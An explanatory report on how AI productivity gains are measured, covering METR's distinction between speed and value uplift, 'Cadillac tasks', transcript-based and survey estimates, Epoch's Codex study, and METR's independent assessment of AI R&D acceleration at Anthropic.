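When AI makes a task quicker, people do more of it, including work they would never have done by hand. Because of this task substitution, a person can finish tasks ten times as fast with AI without producing ten times as much value. In January 2026, an AI judge estimated that seven METR staff were about 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the work they did with a coding agent. METR believes their overall productivity rose much less.

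### Three kinds of uplift

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, define three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- **Uplift on old tasks** is the speed ratio for the tasks a person would choose to do without AI.
- **Uplift on new tasks** is the speed ratio for the tasks the person chooses once AI is available.
- **Uplift in value** is the value the person produces with AI divided by the value produced without it, in the same number of hours.

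They show that, under certain assumptions,

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

In an example from METR, a software engineer works eight hours a day, half on documents and half on pull requests. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't change the time documents take.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 4, at 1 hour each | 4, at 1 hour each |
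| Pull requests | 4, at 1 hour each | 8, at half an hour each |

The old tasks take eight hours without AI and six with it, a ratio of 1.33. The new tasks would take 12 hours without AI and eight with it, a ratio of 1.50. The gain in value depends on how well extra pull requests make up for a lack of documents. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, value rises from 4 to 5.66, a ratio of 1.41.

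The three measures differ more as AI gets faster. If a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, and the rest of the example stays the same, the ratios become 1.67 for old tasks, 2.24 for value and 3.00 for new tasks. Two researchers could measure this engineer's times perfectly and still report gains of 67% and 200%, because one used the old tasks and the other used the new ones.

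### Why the order holds

The result assumes that the person has a fixed number of hours and that AI makes no task slower. It also assumes that the person knows how long each task takes and divides the time to produce the most value, and that doubling the amount of every task doubles the value.

To find the lower limit, suppose the engineer keeps the old mix of tasks after getting AI. The old day's work now takes six hours, and the other two hours are enough to do a third more of everything, which gives 1.33 times the old value. The engineer can choose a better mix, so the actual uplift in value is at least 1.33.

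The upper limit comes from considering the new day's work without AI, which would take 12 hours. In eight hours, the engineer could do two thirds of each part of it and produce two thirds of its value. The work the engineer actually chose without AI must have been worth at least that much, so the value with AI is at most 1.5 times the value without it.

*V₀* and *V₁* are the value without and with AI, and *O* and *N* are the uplift on old and new tasks. The two steps give V₁ ≥ O · V₀ and V₀ ≥ V₁ ÷ N, so O ≤ V₁ ÷ V₀ ≤ N. Economists have long used the same inequality to measure the cost of living when people buy more of whatever has become cheaper. METR traces it to a 1924 paper by Konüs.

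The order can fail if people misjudge how much AI speeds them up, as the developers in METR's first trial did. Suppose the engineer believes that AI speeds up pull requests, but each one takes 1.2 hours with AI instead of one. The engineer switches to two documents and five pull requests a day. The uplift is then 0.91 on old tasks and 0.88 on new tasks, but value falls to 0.79 of what it was, which is lower than both uplifts. METR lists other reasons the order might fail, such as that people may spend time on AI now to learn skills that will be useful later.

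### Cadillac tasks

METR calls a task that someone does only because AI has made it quicker a "Cadillac task." The name comes from a comparison in an earlier draft, *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026). If a Cadillac drops to the price of a Toyota, a Toyota buyer who switches gets a nicer car but gains less than the full difference between the old prices, because they had already decided the Cadillac wasn't worth that much extra.

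Suppose a researcher spends one hour of an eight-hour day having an agent build a data dashboard that would take 20 hours by hand, and AI doesn't speed up the other seven hours of work. The whole day's tasks would take 27 hours without AI, so the uplift on those tasks is 27 ÷ 8, or about 3.4. The uplift on the tasks the researcher would have done without AI is 1. The researcher must think the dashboard is worth at least the hour it took, but had never thought it worth 20. If it is worth as much as an hour and a half of ordinary work, the uplift in value is 8.5 ÷ 8, or about 1.06.

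*Formal Uplift* describes how one of its authors began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Earlier tools had reduced the work involved, but not enough to make the apps worth building. Cunningham and Whitfill say the gain in value was modest, even though shrinking months of work to minutes can feel like a huge gain.

This matters for comparisons with benchmarks because a higher score often means a model can do longer or harder tasks. Some of those will be tasks that people badly wanted done but lacked the resources to do, and others will be optional extras ("Cadillac tasks"). The time saved per task could be the same for both.

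Few studies measure only one kind of uplift. METR (2026) suggests that the tasks in its two developer trials lie somewhere between old and new tasks, and developers in the second trial also withheld some tasks. In a survey, technical workers reported a median speed gain of 3 times but a value gain of only 1.4 to 2 times.

### An estimate for the whole economy

In November 2025, Anthropic used chat logs to estimate how much AI could raise productivity across the United States. It used its Claude model to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would take with and without AI. By these estimates, the average task would take a person about 1.4 hours alone, and AI cut the time by about 80%. Anthropic then matched the conversations to O\*NET, a US government list of the tasks that make up each occupation.

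METR sums up the rest of the calculation in one line. The tasks people regularly use Claude for make up about 11% of all work, weighted by wages, so the gain in output is

0.11 × ln 5 = 0.11 × 1.61 ≈ 0.18, or roughly 18%

This calculation uses Hulten's theorem, under which a small improvement in one task raises total output by the size of the improvement times the task's share. If a task with an 11% share gets 1% faster, output rises by 0.11%. Adding up many such steps, from the original speed to five times that speed, gives a total gain proportional to the logarithm of the speedup. Anthropic spread this gain over ten years, to give every US employer time to adopt AI, and arrived at 1.8% a year.

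The sum is valid for a large improvement only if the task's share of working time stays at 11% throughout. Cunningham's draft shows how much depends on this by considering a fivefold speedup on tasks that take 10% of a person's time, under different elasticities of substitution, which measure how readily people shift their work toward the tasks that have become faster to do.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if the tasks took 10% of time before AI | Gain if they take 10% of time with AI |
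|---|---|---|
| 0 (people keep the same mix of tasks) | 8.7% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 26% |
| 1 (shares of time stay the same) | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 (people shift heavily toward cheaper tasks) | 40% | 8.7% |

One column rises as the other falls. If people shift heavily toward tasks that AI speeds up, a task that takes 10% of their time today took a much smaller share before AI, so speeding it up added little value.

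METR thinks Anthropic's estimate is probably too high, although Anthropic weighted tasks by how people worked before AI, which might suggest that it is too low. METR's reason is that each O\*NET entry covers many different tasks. One entry covers preparing "invoices, reports, memos, letters, financial statements, and other documents." AI may speed up the particular memos that people bring to Claude by a factor of five without speeding up the other work in that entry as much.

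Suppose an office assistant works 40 hours a week and spends four of them writing memos by hand. After adopting AI, the assistant spends three hours on memos, still by hand, and one hour using AI to produce summaries that would otherwise take five. Writing still takes 10% of the week, and every conversation in the logs shows a fivefold speedup, so the formula gives a gain of about 17%. But the true gain is between 0 and 10%, because the old tasks are no faster than before and the new week's work would take 44 hours without AI.

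People are also more likely to use Claude when they expect it to help, so the logged tasks probably have larger speedups than other tasks. Anthropic acknowledges this and also notes that the logs leave out any time people spend checking or improving Claude's work after the conversation ends.

Anthropic (2026) later recalculated the yearly gain under other assumptions:

| Assumption | Added productivity growth per year |
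|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 points |
| Time savings multiplied by Claude's success rate | 1.0 to 1.2 points |
| Elasticity of 0.5 between tasks in a job | 0.7 to 0.9 points |
| Both of these changes | 0.6 to 0.8 points |
| Elasticity of 1.5, with no adjustment for success | 2.2 to 2.6 points |

Multiplying by the success rate partly accounts for unreliability, but it treats a failed attempt as saving no time, when it actually wastes time. None of these versions resolves METR's objection, because they all apply one speedup to all the work within an O\*NET entry.

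The calculation also assumes that people use the time they save to produce more. For *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in mid-2025. Those who had used generative AI in the past week said it cut their working time by an average of 3.8%. But the correlation between workers' time savings and changes in their output was 0.008, or practically zero. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly took the gain as leisure on the job. That has value for the worker, although it would not appear in an employer's figures. Workers estimated both quantities themselves, and errors in such estimates can hide a real correlation.

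### METR's analysis of its own transcripts

Trials are getting harder to run as fewer people agree to work without AI, so METR tested a cheaper method on its own technical staff. Seven of them produced 5,305 Claude Code transcripts in January 2026. For each person and each day, METR calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI ÷ time with AI

This is an estimate of the uplift on new tasks, and only on those that people did with Claude Code.

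To estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, METR first used GPT-4o to summarize what the agent did in long transcripts, leaving the code changes intact. METR then used GPT-5 to judge which requests had succeeded and estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same results. It instructed GPT-5 to exclude failed or abandoned work and time spent setting up agents.

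METR estimated the time spent with AI by dividing the day into 10-minute windows and counting each one in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was using several agents. This rough measure can overstate or understate the time. A message that takes ten seconds to type counts as ten minutes, while half an hour spent reading the agent's code may not count.

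| Staff member | Time savings factor | Average number of main agents running | Hours with Claude Code per active day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 2.3 | 11.3 |
| B | 6.3 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| C | 5.1 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| D | 3.9 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| E | 3.3 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| F | 3.2 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| G | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Allowing for day-to-day variation, the factors range from about 1.5 to 13. People who ran more agents at once tended to have higher factors, but the extra tasks people run in parallel may be worth less.

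METR checked the judge's estimates against 34 made by staff, mostly for their own transcripts. The two were typically within a factor of two or three of each other, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic scale. Nobody did the tasks by hand, so the check only shows agreement between two sets of guesses. The judge's estimates are precise enough to distinguish a factor of 10 from a factor of 1 or 100, but not 3 from 5.

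### Why the factor is an upper bound

METR treats each person's time-savings factor as a soft upper bound on their real gain, partly because of "Cadillac tasks", which people would not have done without AI. One staff member said that 3.5 of the 8 pull requests in the check were such tasks. They made up about 47% of the estimated time the 8 would have taken without AI. If they had no value, a factor of 6 would fall to about 3.2. Anthropic found in a study of its own staff that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have been done.

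The most extreme case was a transcript with a factor of 196. Staff member A sent the agent two messages asking it to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification. The judge estimated that this would take 785 minutes, or about 13 hours, by hand. Few people would spend that long on such a comparison. A's averages for the month imply about 130 hours of unaided work per active day, so A could not have done most of it without AI.

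The judge's estimates also seem too high. They were longer than the human estimates in most of the 34 cases. Staff usually work on what they know best, so they would need less time than a typical experienced engineer. The judge also read each transcript separately, so it could miss that someone later undid the work. When METR asked several staff how much faster they had been on particular days, every answer was below the judge's figure. Even those answers could be too high, because developers in METR's first trial had overestimated their own speedup.

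The factor applies only to hours spent with Claude Code. If a person is 4 times as fast for four hours and spends another four in meetings, the day's output would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the overall factor is 2.5. METR calls the factor a "soft" upper bound on the overall speedup because someone might gain more from AI in other work, such as research with a chatbot, though it thinks this is unlikely for these seven people.

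### Epoch AI's study of OpenAI's Codex

Epoch AI applied a similar method to the public code of OpenAI's Codex agent. The data covered 7,524 merged pull requests from April 2025 to June 2026, and Epoch focused on 41 core contributors with permission to change the code directly. Epoch had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to make each change without AI, then used the middle estimate.

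Epoch divided each pull request's hours evenly among the days on which its author saved changes for it, then added up each contributor's hours for each day. A "contributor-day" is one person's work on one such day.

| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours of estimated work | At least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
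| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The share of days with at least 12 hours of estimated work more than tripled between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. If the estimates are roughly right, the growth in the last column is hard to explain without AI, because nobody can do 24 hours of work by hand in a normal day.

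The study still can't show how much of the change AI caused, because it has no comparison group of engineers working without AI on the same project. Other things also changed over those months, including the project and the people working on it. The first row suggests that such changes can affect the share, which was twice as high in the project's first weeks as later in 2025, although the models were improving.

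The data also don't include how long anyone worked. A contributor-day with 12 hours of estimated work could be four hours with an agent or a very long day, so nobody can calculate a speed ratio from these figures. Work may also be counted on the wrong day. If an engineer thinks about a problem all week and saves the code on Friday, all the hours count toward Friday.

The size of the estimates is also uncertain. The three models ranked pull requests almost identically, but for the typical pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. A day that reaches 12 hours by one model's estimates might reach only five by another's. This affects the percentages more than the upward trend, unless the errors changed over time, which could have happened if newer agents write longer code for the same result and the judges count the extra length as extra work. METR's check of its judge does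 not rule this out, because that judge worked from whole transcripts and Epoch's worked from only the finished changes.

Even perfect estimates would give only an upper bound on the time saved because, as Epoch points out, the engineers would have built less or built it differently without AI.

### From more code to more value

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to get from the amount of code to its value. Anthropic had reported that its average contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers spend a share *β* of their time coding, their shares of time stay the same, and code output rises by a factor *M*, then

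uplift in value = M^β

With half the time spent coding, this gives √8, or 2.8. The same calculation applies to METR's engineer, whose pull requests doubled and whose value rose by √2, or 1.41. If the shares of time change, the 2.8 figure changes little, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities from 0.5 to 2, because a larger speedup in coding then goes with less time spent on it, and a smaller one with more.

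The formula assumes that each line of code is as useful as it used to be. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is lower, at about 2.5, partly because AI probably speeds up unimportant code the most. AI may also use more lines for the same job. If it uses 1.83 times as many, a rough figure from METR's first trial, real code output has risen only 4.4 times and the uplift is about 1.8 to 2.1. The uplift would be lower still if some of the code is barely worth having, or if researchers spend extra time coding because AI has made it more fun. But the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding, which would raise the uplift. Kwa thinks an uplift below 2 is unlikely, but others at METR disagree.

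## What do AI companies' staff surveys show beside their evaluations?

In March 2026, the median respondent in a poll of Anthropic's research staff estimated that AI let them produce four times as much as they could without it. The next month, Anthropic wrote that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace of progress. In November, METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before late 2025. The poll answers are higher partly because one person's work can speed up more than a whole company's progress, and probably also because people overestimate their own gains.

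### Anthropic's surveys and scores

Anthropic publishes a system card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, with each major model, and a broader risk report every few months. One risk it tracks is AI R&D acceleration, the speeding up of AI research and development by AI itself. According to wunan, in *wunan's shortform*, every AI research test in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card was close to saturation, the point where scores are so high that a test can't show further progress. Anthropic also asked its staff how much AI helped them:

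| Date and model | Evaluation or usage result | Who answered | Reported gain | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 | AI research tests close to saturation | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Productivity: median 2 times, mean over 3 times | Below its threshold for automated research |
| December 2025, models in daily use | About 20 actions in a row without human input, up from 10 | 132 engineers and researchers | Productivity: 1.5 times, up from 1.2 a year earlier | Staff can fully delegate 0–20% of their work |
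| February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 | Time horizon of about 12 hours | Fewer than 20 staff | Productivity: about 2 times | Very low risk of catastrophe from automated research |
| April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview | Completed two of three research tasks of over 40 hours | 130 research staff | Output compared with no AI: median 4 times | Well short of doubling the pace of progress |
| October 2026, strongest internal model | Benchmark index rising 1.9 times as fast as before, by METR's calculation | Staff who answered informal polls | Speed at their own work: average 12 times | In November, threshold for AI-accelerated progress met |

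The December figures come from Anthropic's study of its own staff and a summary of it, *Anthropic Study* (2025). The result on 40-hour tasks comes from the Mythos Preview system card, as reported in Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

The reported gains rose over the year, but the rows don't show a clean trend because the questions differed and heavy users probably gain more than the average employee. Kwa notes that another internal measure, the amount of code per contributor, also rose, to 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. This supports the staff's impression that AI was helping more, but doesn't confirm any particular figure.

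### Which evidence did Anthropic rely on?

Anthropic relied on internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey for its February 2026 risk report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its original review, METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

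METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations had since found that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key areas, and nobody had reported the model automating any of them. It also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research substantially long before then.

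Mythos Preview's scores and the staff's estimates differed widely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model must make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

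The test result therefore grew about 17-fold in 11 months, while the gains staff reported roughly doubled between the small surveys and the March poll. This task, like the script in METR's pilot with Fable 5, suits AI unusually well. Anthropic says the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and warns against expecting the same gain in real training.

Anthropic also tested research judgment on its staff's own work. It found 129 moments at which a researcher using Claude had taken an unproductive detour, and had models suggest the next step based only on what had happened up to that point. Another copy of Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's actual next step. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

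Anthropic had picked those moments because the researcher's choice was poor, which favored the models. On 127 other moments where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If decisions were split evenly between the two kinds, the judge would prefer Mythos Preview's suggestions about 42% of the time. Anthropic treats the result as an early sign of progress.

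The system card's conclusion is closer to this mixed picture than to the 52-fold speedup or the fourfold gain. Kwa quotes Anthropic as saying that the acceleration was mostly in engineering work and less in research judgment. Anthropic has not published how it arrived at its estimate of "well short of" a doubling, so outsiders can't tell how much weight it gave the poll. It later wrote that the true gain in March was probably somewhat below the poll's figure.

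By August 2026, test scores were even less useful for setting an upper limit. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, and that the company kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it than before.

### From a person's gain to a company's pace

Researchers also need computing power, or compute, to run experiments and train models. Faster staff may simply wait longer for their results. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt to allow for this:

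change in pace = L^0.55 × C^0.45

*L* is how many times as much work researchers get done, and *C* is how many times as much compute they have. To find the effect of AI assistance alone, set *C* to 1. The formula then gives:

| Gain in researchers' output | Change in the pace of progress |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 3 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times |
| 12 times | 3.9 times |

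To double the pace, researchers must get about 3.5 times as much done. The fourfold gain in the March poll would be enough, which conflicts with Anthropic's April statement. If the true gain was 2.5 times, the pace would be about 1.7 times the pace without AI, and Anthropic's conclusion would be easier to defend.

The exponents are Greenblatt's guess. If compute matters more than he assumes, even a large personal gain would have little effect on the company's pace. Outside estimates of the personal gain were also lower than the poll's. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated the research engineering speedup at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times.

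People's attention may also limit the gain. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even staff in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents.

The same study followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This is better evidence than the answers people give when asked to imagine working without AI. But employees may have adopted the tools when they had more work suited to the tools, and the value of their output may not have risen in proportion.

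### Scores on work that staff delegate

OpenAI and Anthropic have both scored agents on their employees' real tasks. Because people wanted these tasks done, using them removes one common difference between a benchmark and a productivity study.

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. Task length is the time a person would need, as in METR's time horizons, and success means that the agent finished without help. Both are harder to establish for live work than for a benchmark. Researchers usually haven't done the tasks they delegate, so there is no human time to compare with and no finished solution to check against.

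Errors in the estimated lengths could move many tasks into or out of the two-to-four-hour group. METR found that its AI judge and staff typically differed by a factor of two or three on similar estimates. If OpenAI made the same errors in both months, the rise since March is more reliable than either percentage.

The increase is large when converted to time horizons. On a curve with a slope of 0.6, the average for METR's tasks, a rise from 23% to 46% at the same task length means the horizon grew about 3.4-fold in seven months, or doubled every four months. Anthropic gives the same doubling time for public models.

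The time saved depends on what happens when an agent fails. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and the researcher discards failed work. In March, an agent could save time only if instructing it and checking its work took less than about 41 minutes. By October, the limit was 83 minutes.

Success also varied widely with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing serving code, which runs finished models for users. For a three-hour task, those rates limit the average time saved to 142 and 45 minutes. A researcher who mostly monitors training could therefore gain much more from the same model than one who writes serving code.

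Staff choose which tasks to delegate, so the success rate can change even if the agents stay the same. Suppose agents can complete 46 of 100 tasks, and researchers learn to keep for themselves 20 of the tasks the agents would fail. The success rate rises from 46% to 58%. If researchers instead give a better model harder tasks, the success rate understates the improvement. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because tasks of the same length can vary a lot in difficulty.

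For a similar measure of Claude Code, Anthropic had a Claude model read each session and count it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

This can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%, because the tasks, agents and standards differ. A model may also rate work from its own model family too highly. If neither the user nor the judge detects a mistake, the session counts as a success. Neither company's success rate measures how long people spend giving instructions or checking the results.

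### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR studied whether Anthropic's models were improving faster and how much of the change was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and data on AI use, but did not use the unreleased models.

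The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly the scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year after October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before

If scores had risen by 10 points a year and then rose by 19, the acceleration would be 1.9.

| Analysis | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
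|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The main interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of models and from the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. That assumption matters because an index has no natural unit. If the steps between difficult tasks are smaller than the index implies, newer models have gained less than their scores suggest. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

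METR offered two explanations for the lower figure with other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have made the later acceleration look larger than it was. Scores from unreleased models were still rising quickly after Mythos Preview, which was important evidence against a single jump.

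Like the benchmarks it combines, the index is limited to well-specified tasks with answers that researchers can grade. The models' open-ended research skills may be improving more slowly.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try many more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

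If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the old rate. By Greenblatt's formula, researchers would need to get about 2.9 times as much done to reach that rate. That is below the fourfold gain in the March poll and far below the twelvefold gain in October. The calculation combines two guesses, but it shows that METR's estimate is compatible with a large gain for each researcher even if the poll figures are wrong.

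The October figure came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence. Staff estimated how much the strongest internal model sped up their own work, so even accurate estimates would not have measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

### What did Anthropic redact?

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and say where they depended on missing evidence.

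Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the removed material included an analysis of possible bottlenecks. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) Bottlenecks determine whether faster staff lead to faster progress. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check the reasoning.

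The undisclosed evidence was also inconclusive. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to combine it too. Readers can examine the index and its range of 1.1 to 2.9, but they must largely trust METR for the narrower judgment of about two.

### The dispute over the August risk report

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR read a private version. According to Brinsa, the central estimate in that version was a speedup of just under 2x, which Anthropic considered more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed 2x.

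According to Brinsa, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so the data can't show whether Anthropic's acceleration was above or below two.

The line mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

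Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The conclusion therefore did not rest on staff polls or any single model's score.

### METR's survey of 349 workers

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers to separate gains in speed from gains in value. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. METR asked one question about speed and three about value, which it defined as what the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

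The median reported gain was 3x for speed but only 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the question. One value question was how many months equally valuable work would have taken without AI. Another was how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement. A third was what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI.

The answers to the first and third questions should have been roughly equivalent. Someone who would need two months to match last month's work should also say they would have produced half its value in one month. METR found a meaningful gap between the two sets of answers, which suggests people find these quantities hard to estimate. A company could report a noticeably different gain just by choosing another question.

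METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR leans toward thinking they adjusted their answers because they knew about its earlier finding that developers overestimate AI's help. But they may have overcorrected. Their work may also differ from other people's, or give them fewer chances to switch to tasks where AI helps most.

METR examined the seven people who gave at least two value estimates of 10 times or more. It could see published work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more, lacked enough information about another two, and thought the last person did have agents doing an impressive amount of work. Even in that case, METR suspected that the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value.

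The sample does not represent technical workers in general. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. Many respondents used AI heavily, and people with strong views about it may have been more willing to take part. METR paid about 70% of the participants and removed 10 others whose answers had many inconsistencies.

The respondents also said they would give up a median of 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. That fits a belief in large gains, but METR considers it weak evidence. Employers receive most of the value of their employees' work, so an employee's willingness to pay is a poor measure of that value. METR also used a Claude model to estimate the salaries.

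### Can larger surveys or better questions help?

Anthropic's smallest surveys were too small to give a precise average, even for the staff they were meant to represent. Suppose a company surveys 15 randomly chosen employees and lists their answers from lowest to highest. A 95% interval for the median among all employees runs from about the 4th answer to the 12th. With 130 people, it runs from about the 54th to the 77th, a much smaller share of the list.

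A single extreme answer shifts the mean even more in a small group. If one of 15 people reports a gain of 17x instead of 2x, the mean rises by 1, for example from 2x to 3x, while the median may not change. Such answers could explain why the mean gain in the Opus 4.5 survey was over 3x when the median was 2x.

A larger sample does not correct an error that most respondents share. Developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, and METR knows of no other study that has compared perceived and measured gains in the same quantity for the same people. The size of the error among AI company staff in 2026 is unknown, but it could be smaller because they have much more practice with AI than those developers had.

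In its March poll, Anthropic asked staff about their output on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway, which was better than asking about productivity in general. If staff had answered exactly that question, the result would have left out most of the extra work that AI makes worthwhile, and might even have understated the gain in value.

But Anthropic acknowledges that many respondents may not have considered such subtleties. For example, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced a type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. If Anthropic would never have had an employee spend that long on it, this was a Cadillac task, and counting the four years as time saved would greatly overstate the gain.

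METR suspects that people who answer Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they now do with AI. If the poll's fourfold gain was a gain in speed, and it exceeded the gain in value by as much as in METR's survey, the gain in value would be about 1.9 to 2.7 times. This adjustment is rough because the two surveys asked different people.

METR recommends that AI companies ask about value and survey managers or people who study productivity, who may judge employees more accurately than employees judge themselves. It also wants to ask the same people the same questions over time. That would show whether their forecasts match the gains they later report, but not whether either is accurate.

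### Companies' interests

AI companies can benefit from reporting either a large gain or a small one. A large gain advertises the product to customers and can attract investors. METR's assessment came out as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). A small gain can keep a company below its own safety threshold and make new regulation seem less urgent.

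Companies sometimes publish evidence of faster research alongside warnings about it. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI described how it uses AI in research, while its chief scientist called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Such a warning does not show whether the estimated gain is too high or too low.

These interests don't prove that either company distorted its figures. Anthropic published the fourfold gain but said it was probably too high, and it gave METR enough access to challenge its risk report. Still, each company chose which survey questions to ask and which results to publish. METR took no payment from Anthropic and kept control of its methods and conclusions, but it accepted free use of the company's models. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests for data, so METR did not fully control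 which evidence it saw.

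## Have productivity gains kept pace with benchmark scores?

Existing studies can't show whether productivity gains have kept pace with benchmark scores. The time horizons of the best public models rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. Productivity estimates also tended to rise, but they come from different people, comparisons and methods, so they don't form a series that can be compared with the scores.

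### The rise in time horizons

| Date | Model | Tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Original set of 170 | 59 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Original set | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Original set | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Second set of 228 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models | New, harder tasks | Up to 27 hours |

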